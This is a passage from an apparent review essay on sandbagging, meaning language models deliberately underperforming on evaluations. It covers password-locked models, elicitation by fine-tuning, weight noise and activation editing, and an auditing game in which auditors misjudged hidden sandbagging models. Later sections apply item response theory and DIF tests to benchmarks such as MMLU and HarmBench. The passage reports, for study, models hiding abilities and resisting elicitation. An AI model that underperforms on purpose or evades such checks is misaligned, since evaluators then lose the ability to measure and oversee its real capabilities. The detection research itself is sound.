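Asking a model outright whether it is sandbagging is less useful. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked several ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging, including whether their training had taught them to underperform strategically on certain evaluations. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly answered yes to three and Llama-3.1-8B to six, but three other models made no such mistakes.

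### Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the correct answers in a set of demonstrations more likely. If the model already has the ability, training only has to change when the model uses it, which should take far fewer examples than teaching the ability from scratch.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. MMLU required a few hundred, perhaps because its single-letter answers carry much less information than full solutions. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, and training on some problems could unlock abilities hidden behind a different password.

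The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, whose answers were often wrong, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but remained below their scores with the password, regardless of the number of examples.

Reinforcement learning is an alternative when no good demonstrations exist but an evaluator can recognise a right answer. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 solutions per round and trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the ability in coding and code criticism, but it did worse in mathematics, where the model produced too few right answers to learn from.

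Later work mostly supports fine-tuning. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) locked eleven models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on school science questions. Fine-tuning recovered an average of 90% to 103% of the performance gap, depending on the model.

### Noise in the weights

Tice and colleagues proposed a third method in 2024. The evaluator adds a small random number to each of the model's weights, reruns the test, and repeats this with increasing amounts of noise. The idea is that whatever suppresses the ability is more fragile than the ability itself, so noise may disrupt the suppression first. An ordinary model has no suppression to disrupt, so its score should only fall.

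Tice and colleagues tested the effect of adding noise on multiple-choice benchmarks, using models they had prompted or fine-tuned to sandbag and ordinary models for comparison. They measured the improvement ratio, which is the best accuracy at any noise level divided by the accuracy without noise. A model that scores 40% without noise and at best 50% with it has a ratio of 1.25. Adding noise, which unlike fine-tuning needs no demonstrations, often raised the sandbagging models' scores, and Tice and colleagues considered it a reliable way to detect them.

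Later results have been weaker. When Taylor and colleagues tested a variant on two models trained to underperform, the ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.038 where they did not. The difference is statistically significant but too small to classify a single model confidently. Because the ratio uses the best of several noisy runs, even an honest model will often score slightly above 1. On Le and colleagues' eleven locked models, noise recovered at most 3% of the gap.

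The method works better when the suppression comes from a prompt. Taylor and colleagues saw ratios of about 2 in models they had told to sandbag. But an evaluator who can see the prompt needs the method least in this case, because deleting the instruction is easier.

### The methods compared

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared all three methods on four models whose prompts gave them an incentive to answer wrongly. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, where guessing would yield 25%. Fine-tuning here means training only a small set of added weights on four demonstrations.

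| Model | No intervention | Five worked examples | Noise | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 16% | 33% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 73% | 56% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 51% | 46% | 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 20% | 41% | 74% |

Only fine-tuning raised every model's score substantially. Worked examples were the best method for Qwen but lowered Mistral's score. The fine-tuning figures are averages of five runs that varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of about 11 points for Qwen, so one disappointing run is weak evidence.

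On two password-locked Mistral models, prompting instead worked better than fine-tuning. Prompting with five worked examples brought accuracy to 58% and 51%, whereas the same light fine-tuning reached only 39% and 21%. This seems to contradict Le and colleagues, but four multiple-choice demonstrations may have been too few, given that Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds on MMLU. Prompting may also have succeeded because the locks were weak. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that they made no special effort to make their own models resist prompts, so such models are a poor test of prompting.

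Le and colleagues also developed a method that edits a model's internal activity while it runs. They record this activity when the model answers honestly and when it underperforms, find the direction in which the two differ, and set the activity along that direction to its value in the honest runs. On the eleven locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap without training. However, the honest runs used the password, which a real evaluator would not have. In a check on one small model, a version that did not use the password recovered only about 28%.

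### The auditing game from the auditors' side

All these experimenters knew which models were hiding ability. Taylor and colleagues tested evaluators who didn't know, giving a team of three or four auditors five models to investigate. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on at least one task, and the other three were honest.

The auditors had the models' weights, all the prompts and the transcripts of five kinds of tests, from graduate-level science questions to hacking puzzles. They also had Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model they knew to be honest, as a reference. They could not compare the five models with one another, since a real evaluator might have only one. In the first phase they had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. In the second they had 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 demonstrations per task from a stronger model.

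For each model, they gave a probability that it was sandbagging. This probability counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for an honest one.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | underperformed on several tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | underperformed on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest | 91% | 49% |
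| Yew | honest | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, so they did worse than coin flips would on average. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the auditors exaggerated some of their probabilities to meet the 90% threshold.

In the first phase, the auditors relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. These included worked examples and 16 system prompts, some deliberately irrelevant, such as Bible verses. Scores rose for honest models too, sometimes by more than for Cedar, and different models responded to different prompts. Tests based only on answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one. The auditors even wrote that Cedar was the only model they would be confident in deploying.

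Transcripts also led the auditors to suspect honest models. Yew was in effect a copy of the reference model, but the auditors expected it to be more capable and read its ordinary mistakes as deliberate. Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, detected signs of deception in Cedar. They also responded to harmless habits in Baobab, such as overusing double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on the results.

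The auditors changed their minds about Cedar because fine-tuning it on a single demonstration raised its scores sharply, especially on the tasks where it had been underperforming most. Taylor and colleagues found after the game that the same method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 percentage points, but the auditors had run out of time before training any model on that task, and they did not train Yew at all.

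Fine-tuning could also make an honest model look suspicious. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the auditors still believed it was sandbagging. The reference model, which they knew to be honest, also gained 10 points on one set of reasoning tasks. Such gains complicate detection but not elicitation, which is why Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune on the tasks being tested rather than rely on detection for now.

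### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Greater accuracy after fine-tuning could also mean that the model has learned something new. In tic-tac-toe, one of the auditors' tests, the opponent always played the same way, so training on a single demonstration taught most models the winning moves and brought them close to a perfect score without revealing any skill at the game. Oak's result is also partly ambiguous. The password raised its score on the hacking puzzles by only 13 points, while training raised it by 35, so about 22 points of the training gain went beyond what the lock had hidden.

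Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much a model absorbs from its training data. Before the model trains on an example, its cost in bits is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Excess description length (EDL) is

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

where ℓᵢ is the cost of example i and L is the average cost of a new example once training is complete. Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, which costs 2 bits per question, and both end at 0.2 bits after 1,000 examples. If the first model's cost drops to 0.2 after five examples, its EDL is 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. If the second model's cost falls steadily over all 1,000, its EDL is about 900 bits. Both begin and end with the same performance, but the first probably had the ability already.

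The amount of training is only a clue, however. Tic-tac-toe took one example to teach, while some of Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models took hundreds to unlock. A better control is to train on demonstrations worse than the model's eventual performance. The locked models trained on Llama-7B's answers and then outperformed Llama-7B, so they could not have gained the extra ability just by copying those answers.

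When a developer releases a model's weights, an ability that a little fine-tuning would teach is as relevant as one it would reveal, because anyone who can download the model can also train it. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, it fine-tuned the model adversarially to find out whether a malicious user could push it past the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methodology and made 17 recommendations. For a model whose weights stay private, the result of such a test could overstate what users can do with it.

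### When nothing is found

A failed attempt at elicitation does not prove that an ability is absent. Le and colleagues further trained one of their locked models to resist elicitation. Every method they tried, including fine-tuning, then recovered less than a fifth of the gap, even though the password still brought accuracy to within four points of the original level.

A failed attempt to draw out a hidden ability is more reassuring if the method usually reveals such abilities when they exist. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is hiding an ability. If fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities 90% of the time and raises honest models' scores 10% of the time, a failure to raise the score reduces that chance to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72), or 2.7%. If fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities only half the time, the chance falls only to 12%.

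Nobody knows how often hidden ability can be drawn out of models that underperform without having been deliberately trained to. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than these models, and that a model able to recognise training might perform well during it and underperform afterwards. In a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned it later.

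Fine-tuning also has practical drawbacks. Outside evaluators often can't train the model. Good demonstrations may not exist for open-ended research, or for abilities beyond those of the demonstrators. Taylor and colleagues add that training a reasoning model on another model's solutions may disrupt its own way of reasoning.

### Where to aim elicitation

Supporters of invariance tests can reply that their methods take much less work and need only the model's answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) points out that noise injection requires access to a model's weights and probes require access to its internal activity. Comparing two contexts on a 1,000-question benchmark takes 2,000 answers, which anyone who can query the model can collect. Fine-tuning separately on each of 20 topics takes at least 20 training runs, each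 with its own demonstrations and retests.

The auditing game shows why it would help auditors to know which tasks to train on. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points, because Cedar underperformed broadly. Training Oak on other tasks did not raise its score on the puzzles. The auditors had too little time to train on everything, and they cleared Oak without training it on the puzzles, the only task that mattered. If a DIF analysis had shown that the puzzles became unusually hard in one context, the auditors could have trained on them first.

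Testing for differential item functioning (DIF) works only if the suppression differs between the contexts being compared. A password-locked model underperforms on any prompt without the password, so two such prompts could produce equally low scores and no DIF. Person-fit tests, which look for implausible patterns in one set of answers, need no second context, but a close imitation of a weaker model produces few such patterns. In those cases, evaluators would have to fine-tune the model on every task where a hidden ability would be dangerous.

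## The case that human test theory does not fit language models

Critics doubt that item response theory (IRT) and tests for differential item functioning (DIF) carry over to language models, because there are few models, many derive from the same base model, and nobody has defined the population they represent. A school test, by contrast, may have thousands of mostly unrelated takers from a population its designers can identify. If the critics are right, a DIF flag may reflect how the tested models are related, or how the benchmark mixes abilities, rather than an effect of the prompt.

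### Tests calibrated on people

In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare giving human tests to AI with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean that it had died. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. A language model's score on that test has its usual meaning only if the items relate to the trait in the model as they do in that population.

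Measurement invariance makes this a testable claim. Sühr and colleagues write the answer to item i as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ (xi) is the trait, αᵢ the item's intercept, λᵢ its loading and εᵢ random noise. Invariance requires the same intercepts and loadings for people and models. If these differ, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in models, assuming that they have it at all.

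Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard personality questionnaire 100 times and compared its loadings with published ones from 470 people. The item asking whether the respondent is inventive had a loading on open-mindedness of 0.60 in people and 0.25 in GPT-4. Squaring a loading gives the share of variance that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variance in people's answers to this item and about 6% in GPT-4's.

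The example treats repeated runs of one model as a population, which Sühr and colleagues acknowledge is disputable. The runs differed only through randomness in GPT-4's choice of words, and 18 of the 60 items had to be left out because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. Those items might still distinguish GPT-4 from other models.

But studies of several models also cast doubt on human questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises an experiment in which three models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, and their answers lacked the five-trait structure found in people. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models, and a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large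 Language Models?* (2025) tested 17 models for sexism, racism and morality, but avoided factor analysis on the grounds that language models do not meet its assumptions.

All of this concerns attitudes and personality, and mostly compares models with people. Sühr and colleagues extend their argument to tests that have right answers and compare models with each other, as a search for suppressed ability does. MMLU has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law, so a developer who fine-tunes a model on law can raise its total score considerably without improving its chemistry. That model may then have the same total as another model but a lower chance of answering a chemistry question correctly. The total therefore doesn't measure the same thing in both.

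### What the models are a sample of

Analysts set the scale of θ from the sample of test-takers, so what a value of θ means depends on who took the test. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on whether a model is an individual or a population of possible answers, or on what a representative sample of models would be. Some researchers use a handful of models, while *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used more than 4,000 from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. Even that sample represents whatever people chose to upload, and many of the uploads are variants of very few base models.

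The choice of models also affects estimates of item difficulty. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, fitted a two-parameter IRT model to the answers of 1,000 leaderboard models on all 14,042 MMLU questions. They then estimated the difficulties separately from 99 older models, such as Llama-2, and 606 newer ones, such as Llama-3. If IRT held exactly, the two sets of difficulties would differ only in scale and estimation error, and their correlation would be about 0.97. The actual correlation was 0.83. Anchor items that worked the same way in two contexts for one generation of models may therefore need rechecking for the next.

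### Models that share a lineage

Ordinary significance tests count each test-taker as separate evidence. Paquin and Jain found that their 1,000 models included only 869 distinct sets of weights and 50 combinations of base family and size. Two fine-tuned versions of the same base model share most of what they learned in training, so if one fails a question for an unusual reason, the other probably will too.

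A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. If n related models have a correlation of r between their answers to an item, after accounting for ability, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent models. With 21 models and a correlation of only 0.2, that is 21 / 5, or about four.

Dependence between questions causes a similar problem. Paquin and Jain tested whether features of a question's wording predict its difficulty in the same way in science as in other subjects. When they treated all 14,042 questions as independent, the p-value was about 10⁻²⁵. But questions within a subject share sources and formats. When they used a bootstrap that treated the 57 subjects as the independent units, the p-value was 0.06.

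Shared lineage could also account for some of the DIF between families of models. Paquin and Jain used the Mantel-Haenszel method to compare 319 Llama models with three other families, matching models by tenths of the ability range. They found intermediate or large DIF in 30% of MMLU questions for Yi models, 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar. The comparable rate in Maeda and Lu's school tests was about 6%. If most models in a family descend from one or two base models, a gap in a base model's training data would recur throughout the family and look like dozens of independent observations.

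### Many items and few models

The Stanford AIMS Lab, which studies how to measure AI systems, gives two examples of benchmark data. LiveCodeBench has results for 72 models on 1,055 programming problems, and SWE-bench Verified has results for 134 combinations of model and supporting software on 500 problems. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* used only six chatbots, two versions each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

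Answers to 1,055 problems are plenty for estimating a model's ability, but DIF analysis needs precise estimates for each problem, and each problem has only 72 answers. Splitting the models into two groups leaves even fewer answers per group, far below the hundreds that DIF analysts usually want.

In 2026, Preston Botter of Indiana University published an article on benchmarks as measurement systems that lists eight open problems. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, which Botter wrote with Christopher Stewart and others, depends on the answers to three of them. One is whether analysts can trust separate item estimates, anchor items and error rates when the groups of models are small and dependent. The other two concern whether IRT recovers the right parameters when some score levels are rare and the models share lineages. A fitted equation can predict answers well even when its parameters are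 wrong, so good predictions are not enough to settle this.

### How mixed abilities create DIF, and how matching hides it

Suppose a safety benchmark has 50 direct requests for harmful help and 50 requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and a model passes an item by refusing. Two developers' models have these pass rates:

| | Direct requests | Copyright requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 90% | 70% | 80% |
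| Developer B | 70% | 90% | 80% |

An analyst who matches models on the total score treats the two developers' models as equals. On each direct request, the odds of passing are 9 for A and 2.33 for B. The ratio is 3.9, or about −3.2 on the ETS scale, which is more than twice the cut-off for large DIF. All 100 items appear to favour one developer or the other, even if each item fairly measures the one tendency it tests. Matching on direct requests alone compares A's models only with those of B's models that refuse direct requests equally often, and the apparent DIF disappears.

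The same figures could come from real DIF. Suppose B's models refuse direct requests as readily as A's, but phrase their refusals in a way that the scoring software often marks as compliance. All 50 direct requests are then harder to pass for B's models than for A's models with the same tendency to refuse. The scoring error also lowers B's score on direct requests from 90% to 70%. Matching on that score pairs B's models with A's models that refuse less often than they do, and the DIF again goes undetected.

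In both cases, the analyst sees many flags when matching on the total score and none when matching within a type of item. This is a severe form of the anchor problem from human testing, because the fault affects every item in the matching score. Only evidence from outside those items, such as a manual check of the refusals, could distinguish the two explanations.

### The HarmBench audit

Stewart and colleagues looked for both effects in HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that combines several safety datasets. They wanted to know whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests explains the scores. On three of the four relevant datasets, models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%. After exclusions, the audit covered 81 models and 398 HarmBench items: 199 direct requests, 99 requests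 embedded in a longer context and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Two judge models scored each reply, and a reply passed only if both gave it full marks.

To find out how many tendencies the items measure, Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and used IRT models to predict them. The best model with one dimension had a log-loss of 0.322, meaning it gave the true outcome an average probability of about 72% (a geometric mean). A model with a separate dimension for each of the three item types reached 0.258, or about 77%. The dimensions for direct and embedded requests had a correlation of 0.79, but the copyright dimension correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. Even without the copyright items, a model with two dimensions predicted the results better than a model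 with one.

The DIF analysis compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. It sorted the models into three bands of estimated refusal ability and applied the Mantel-Haenszel method within those bands. The usual significance thresholds are unreliable with so few models, so the analysis used the fitted IRT model to simulate 5,000 datasets with no DIF, keeping each language model's developer label. The cutoff was set so that the largest DIF statistic in a dataset exceeded it in only 5% of the simulated datasets. The analysis also included a logistic regression with cutoffs from the same kind of simulation.

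| Models matched on | Flags, Mantel-Haenszel | Flags, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| One score for all 398 items | 13 | 17 |
| Separate scores for three item types | 1 | 2 |
| Separate scores for seven kinds of harm | 2 | 5 |

The drop from 13 flags to 1 is what mixed abilities would produce. However, as Stewart and colleagues acknowledge, scores built from the tested items can hide real differences between developers, so the drop does not show that such differences are absent. Cybercrime is the best category in which to look for them, because it contained all but one of the flags that remained after matching by kind of harm.

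The contrast is also weaker under a less strict cutoff. When Stewart and colleagues gave each item its own 5% threshold, they flagged 94 items when matching on a single score and 50 when matching on separate scores for the three types. Chance alone should produce about 20. Matching by type therefore removed most of the extreme cases but only about half of the milder ones.

Much of the difficulty arises because these models rarely fail. OpenAI's models passed 86.6% of the items on average and Anthropic's passed 88.9%, so a typical item has about three failures in one group and one in the other, spread over three ability bands. The absence of a flag is therefore weak evidence that an item works the same way for both developers' models.

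The 13 flags are also open to doubt. The simulation generates each answer independently given a model's ability, but real models from one developer share data and training methods. Stewart and colleagues warn that this may inflate the apparent DIF. The cutoffs for the single score come from a one-dimensional statistical model, which their own tests reject. The audit therefore gives good evidence that HarmBench measures more than one thing, but does not show whether any item is unfair to either developer.

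A comparison of 48 closed models with 33 open ones produced no DIF flags under any of the three kinds of matching, even though the closed models passed 77.6% of items and the open ones 50.7%. So a large gap in scores does not by itself create them, even in a benchmark that mixes abilities.

### Is MMLU one test or several?

Capability benchmarks might be more uniform than HarmBench, because HarmBench measures willingness to help as well as memory of texts. Paquin and Jain gave each model separate abilities for science and non-science questions on MMLU, and the two correlated at 0.965. Adding the second ability improved predictions of hidden answers by only about 0.00035 in log-loss per answer, compared with 0.064 on HarmBench, which is nearly 200 times as large. For many purposes, a single MMLU score loses little by combining science with other subjects, although a finer division of the 57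 subjects might reveal more.

Some of the additional dimensions may be unrelated to knowledge. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two variants of Mistral 7B differed by only four correct answers on 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names, but one was about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C.

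In a separate experiment on four benchmarks, this kind of pattern was stronger when the scorer compared the probabilities of the option letters rather than the options' full text. A prompt that changes a model's preference for a letter could therefore produce DIF in questions on every subject. Grouping the flagged questions by topic would hide the cause, but an analyst would probably find it by grouping them by correct answer.

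### When the prompt is part of the test-taker

In a persona experiment, the prompt contains both the test question and a description of who is answering it. Schwager and colleagues note that nothing in the model separates the two. Their questionnaire experiment, which varied personas and prompt wording independently, shows how much this can matter. On a standard personality inventory, switching between two prompts with the same meaning moved most models' answers by an average of 0.5 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Answers from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, moved by more than a full point.

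Schwager and colleagues compared the effects of the prompt's form and the persona by calculating form's share of the variation that the two explain together. If the persona explained 10% of the variation in answers to an item and the four elements of form explained 15%, form's share would be 15 / 25, or 60%. Larger models generally responded more to the persona, but even at 14 billion parameters, form's share exceeded 50% on some items.

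Weak personas may be part of the reason. One was a 28-year-old who likes photography and yoga and puts off financial chores, which gives a model little guidance on many personality questions. Schwager and colleagues also took the models' answers from the probabilities of the option symbols, a method that Hua and colleagues blame for much apparent sensitivity. But replies in the wrong format cannot be the whole explanation, because the two largest Qwen models put less than 2.2% of their probability on anything other than the listed options, and their answers still moved by about 0.6 of a step.

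These results bear only indirectly on tests of ability. A change from "agree" to "neutral" is neither a gain nor a loss, and the model may have no settled attitude for the answer to reflect. Some knowledge of chemistry, however, gives a model a basis for choosing the same option however the question is worded, as models did on some DOVE questions. The form of the prompt might therefore matter much less in a chemistry test. An instruction to fail should have a much larger effect than a hobby.

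### Replies to the objections

Some measurement researchers reject the sharp division between people and machines. In *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of people and tests of models both start from the same kind of table, of test-takers and items, and try to infer ability from it. They cite work on 172 models in which 1% to 18% of a benchmark's questions, selected with IRT, were enough to estimate the full score to within 2%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise predicted safety scores for 192 models from a small fraction of the questions. These results are good evidence that IRT describes overall performance usefully, but much weaker evidence about DIF, because a few items with DIF barely affect a total score. Truong and colleagues also say that predictions fail when ability is not fixed and one-dimensional, and they leave safety evaluations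 out of their framework.

Regularization partly addresses the shortage of models. Suppose all 21 OpenAI models pass an item and 3 of the 11 Anthropic models fail it. The estimated odds ratio is infinite because the OpenAI group has no failures to divide by. The logistic regression in the HarmBench audit adds a ridge penalty, which keeps estimates finite by pulling them towards zero. The penalty also shrinks real effects, so it makes the analysis more stable but doesn't supply the missing information.

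Simulated null distributions replace thresholds that assume large samples, and they can show when the analysis itself creates an effect. In Paquin and Jain's first analysis, stronger models seemed to lose more accuracy as questions required longer reasoning, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and their measure of this loss. When they simulated answers with no such effect, the correlation was −0.90. Weak models score close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their scores have little room to fall. When Paquin and Jain built guessing into the response model, only a small effect remained. Similar simulations could address shared lineages by giving related models some of the same quirks, but this would first require estimating how strong those quirks are.

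Multidimensional models deal with mixed abilities directly, as the audit does by scoring item types separately. Luo and colleagues instead place language models and questions on a map, where the log-odds of a right answer fall as the distance between model and question grows. They also estimate each language model's advantage or disadvantage for every correct-answer category, such as "Yes" or "A". Removing this component moved two language models whose totals differed by 14 answers out of 5,761 hundreds of places in the rankings, in opposite directions. Researchers who use multidimensional models must still decide which differences count as ability. An extra dimension for chemistry would make a comparison between two specialised language models fairer, but it could also make a deliberate drop in chemistry scores look like lower ability.

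The lack of a defined population matters less if the conclusions cover only the models tested. Stewart and colleagues limit theirs to one release of one leaderboard and make no general claim about OpenAI or Anthropic. An evaluator who suspects that a particular model is underperforming can accept the same limit, because the question is about that model. Sühr and colleagues also note an advantage over human testing, which is that researchers can change a prompt, or even a model's training, and observe the effect directly. When the same models answer under both prompts, the two groups have identical lineages, so evaluators cannot mistake a difference between developers for an effect of the prompt.

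## What an invariance test adds when one model sits both tests

Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis matches people on ability because its groups contain different people, who may differ in what they know. An evaluator who gives one language model the same items under two prompts doesn't need to match on ability, because the weights are the same both times. If the scoring is sound, a drop larger than chance would explain must come from the change of prompt.

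Experimenters rarely give people the same test twice, because people remember the questions. A model that starts each conversation afresh doesn't remember its first attempt, so experimenters can easily give it the same test in two contexts. This paired comparison already shows whether a context lowers the score, so DIF analysis is worth the extra work only if it shows something more.

### The paired comparison

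McNemar's test is the standard paired comparison for right-or-wrong answers. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* applies it to two measurements of one model on the same sentence pairs. That 2026 paper explains that only the items on which the measurements disagree carry information about a difference. If L is the number of items lost (right under the plain prompt and wrong in the new context) and G the number gained, the statistic is

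χ² = (|L − G| − 1)² / (L + G)

Suppose a model gets 73 of 100 items right under the plain prompt and 61 in the new context, with 18 items lost and 6 gained. McNemar's statistic, with continuity correction, is (18 − 6 − 1)² / 24 = 5.0, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.84. An analyst who compared 73% with 61% as if they came from different items would get an uncorrected chi-square of about 3.3 and would not find the drop significant.

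When few items change, an exact version of the test is safer. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama, treats each changed item as equally likely to favour either model. For 18 losses and 6 gains, the exact p-value is 0.023. The paper uses the paired test rather than an unpaired one because pairing controls for item difficulty.

### Lower ability or harder items

McNemar's test does not separate a fall in ability from a rise in difficulty, and DIF analysis cannot fully separate them either. In the two-parameter model, the log-odds of a right answer to item j are aⱼ(θ − bⱼ), where θ is ability, bⱼ difficulty and aⱼ discrimination. Suppose a context lowers ability by d and also makes item j harder by hⱼ. The log-odds become

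aⱼ(θ − d − bⱼ − hⱼ)

Now add any number k to d and subtract it from every hⱼ. The two changes cancel, and every predicted answer stays the same. In the simplest case, a pure drop in ability predicts the same answers as unchanged ability and a test on which every item is harder by d:

aⱼ((θ − d) − bⱼ) = aⱼ(θ − (bⱼ + d))

Adding a guessing parameter doesn't help, and neither does more data, which only makes the estimate of the sum d + hⱼ for each item more precise.

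Chen and colleagues point out that in their two-group model, given at least three items and large groups, the answers determine everything except this shift. The difference between two items' shifts therefore does not depend on k. But Wallin and Huang caution that a difference of zero does not show that either item is invariant. Uniform suppression shifts every item equally, so DIF analysis alone cannot reveal it.

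Wallin and Huang show that if discriminations may also change, the unit of the ability scale is undetermined, as well as its zero point. We would expect the same answers from a context that halves the differences in ability between models as from one that halves the discrimination of every item.

The missing assumption has to come from outside the answers. If an evaluator holds the item difficulties fixed because the questions have not changed, a uniform drop counts entirely as lower measured ability. If the evaluator instead holds ability fixed because the weights have not changed, the same drop counts as difficulty added by the context. Describing the drop as suppression relies on both facts. Holding the difficulties fixed lets the evaluator measure the drop on the ability scale, and the unchanged weights show that the model has not lost what it learned in training.

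If prompts change task difficulty and model capability together, as *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* argues, then fixed difficulties are the more doubtful assumption. Anchor-free methods assume only that most items are free of DIF. Chen and colleagues defend this weaker assumption for educational testing, where the aim is to find a few faulty items for experts to revise or remove. Exam boards also edit their questions in advance, but nobody has edited a benchmark so that a persona or a mention of testing would leave most of its questions unaffected.

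### The same score from two patterns

Suppose a model with θ = 1 takes a test of 100 items, each with a = 1 and b = 0. The model has a 73% chance of answering each item correctly, so its expected score is 73. One context makes 20 of the items harder by 3 units, and another lowers the model's ability by 0.56.

| | Plain prompt | 20 items harder by 3 | Ability lower by 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance on the 20 items | 73% | 12% | 61% |
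| Chance on the other 80 items | 73% | 73% | 61% |
| Expected score | 73 | 61 | 61 |

If each answer is an independent draw, each context produces about 29 losses and 16 gains. McNemar's statistic is then 3.2 for both, which is not significant. Pairing does not help here because all the items are equally hard, so there are no differences in difficulty to remove. With 1,000 items in the same proportions, the statistic would be about 32 and the drop would be clearly significant, but the statistic would still be the same for both contexts.

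The patterns differ once the evaluator counts the two sets of items separately:

| | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| 20 items harder: those 20 | 12.9 | 0.6 |
| 20 items harder: other 80 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Ability lower: same 20 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| Ability lower: other 80 | 22.9 | 13.1 |

An evaluator who had labelled the 20 items in advance, say as chemistry, would see about 13 losses and 1 gain among them. The exact p-value for that result is 0.002, even though the result on all 100 items was not significant.

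The analysis so far needs only a paired test on each topic. An item response model helps when topics differ in difficulty. A uniform drop in log-odds lowers accuracy by fewer percentage points on an easy topic than on one of medium difficulty, so it can look like selective suppression.

A general drop in ability affects items unevenly when their discriminations differ. A drop of d lowers the log-odds on item j by aⱼ × d, so if discriminations range from 0.5 to 2, the log-odds fall four times as much on the most discriminating item as on the least, even without DIF. An uneven pattern is therefore evidence of selective suppression only if it is more uneven than the discriminations predict. The evaluator cannot estimate the discriminations from one model's answers and has to use other models, with the difficulties of small and related samples.

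The total score is least informative when gains and losses cancel. Suppose a context makes the same 20 items harder by 3 and the other 80 easier by 1.03. The chance of a correct answer on the 80 items rises to 88%, and the expected score stays at 73. About 20 answers change from right to wrong and about 20 from wrong to right, so McNemar's test detects no change. A DIF analysis anchored on the majority of items would attribute the gain to a 1.03 rise in ability and estimate that the 20 items had become 4.03 harder. However the analysis divides the change between ability and difficulty, it shows that the 20 items have moved 4.03 units relative to the rest. If those were the questions about weapons, the unchanged total would be badly misleading.

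A change of context can raise some of a language model's scores and lower others, at least on questionnaires. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. Switching from English to Chinese tended to raise scores for loyalty and respect for authority and to lower those for fairness and agreeableness. The answers are self-descriptions that can't be right or wrong, so they don't show how often a context raises a model's ability on some topics while lowering it on others.

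### Testing conditions as groups in human research

Psychologists have used invariance tests in the same way, with groups defined by how people took the test. In *Stereotype Threat and Group Differences in Test Performance*, Wicherts, Dolan and Hessen (2005) applied them to experiments on stereotype threat, the theory that negative stereotypes about a group's ability can lower its members' test scores. They argued that a reminder of a stereotype does not change anyone's mathematical ability in the short term, so if it lowers scores, it violates invariance.

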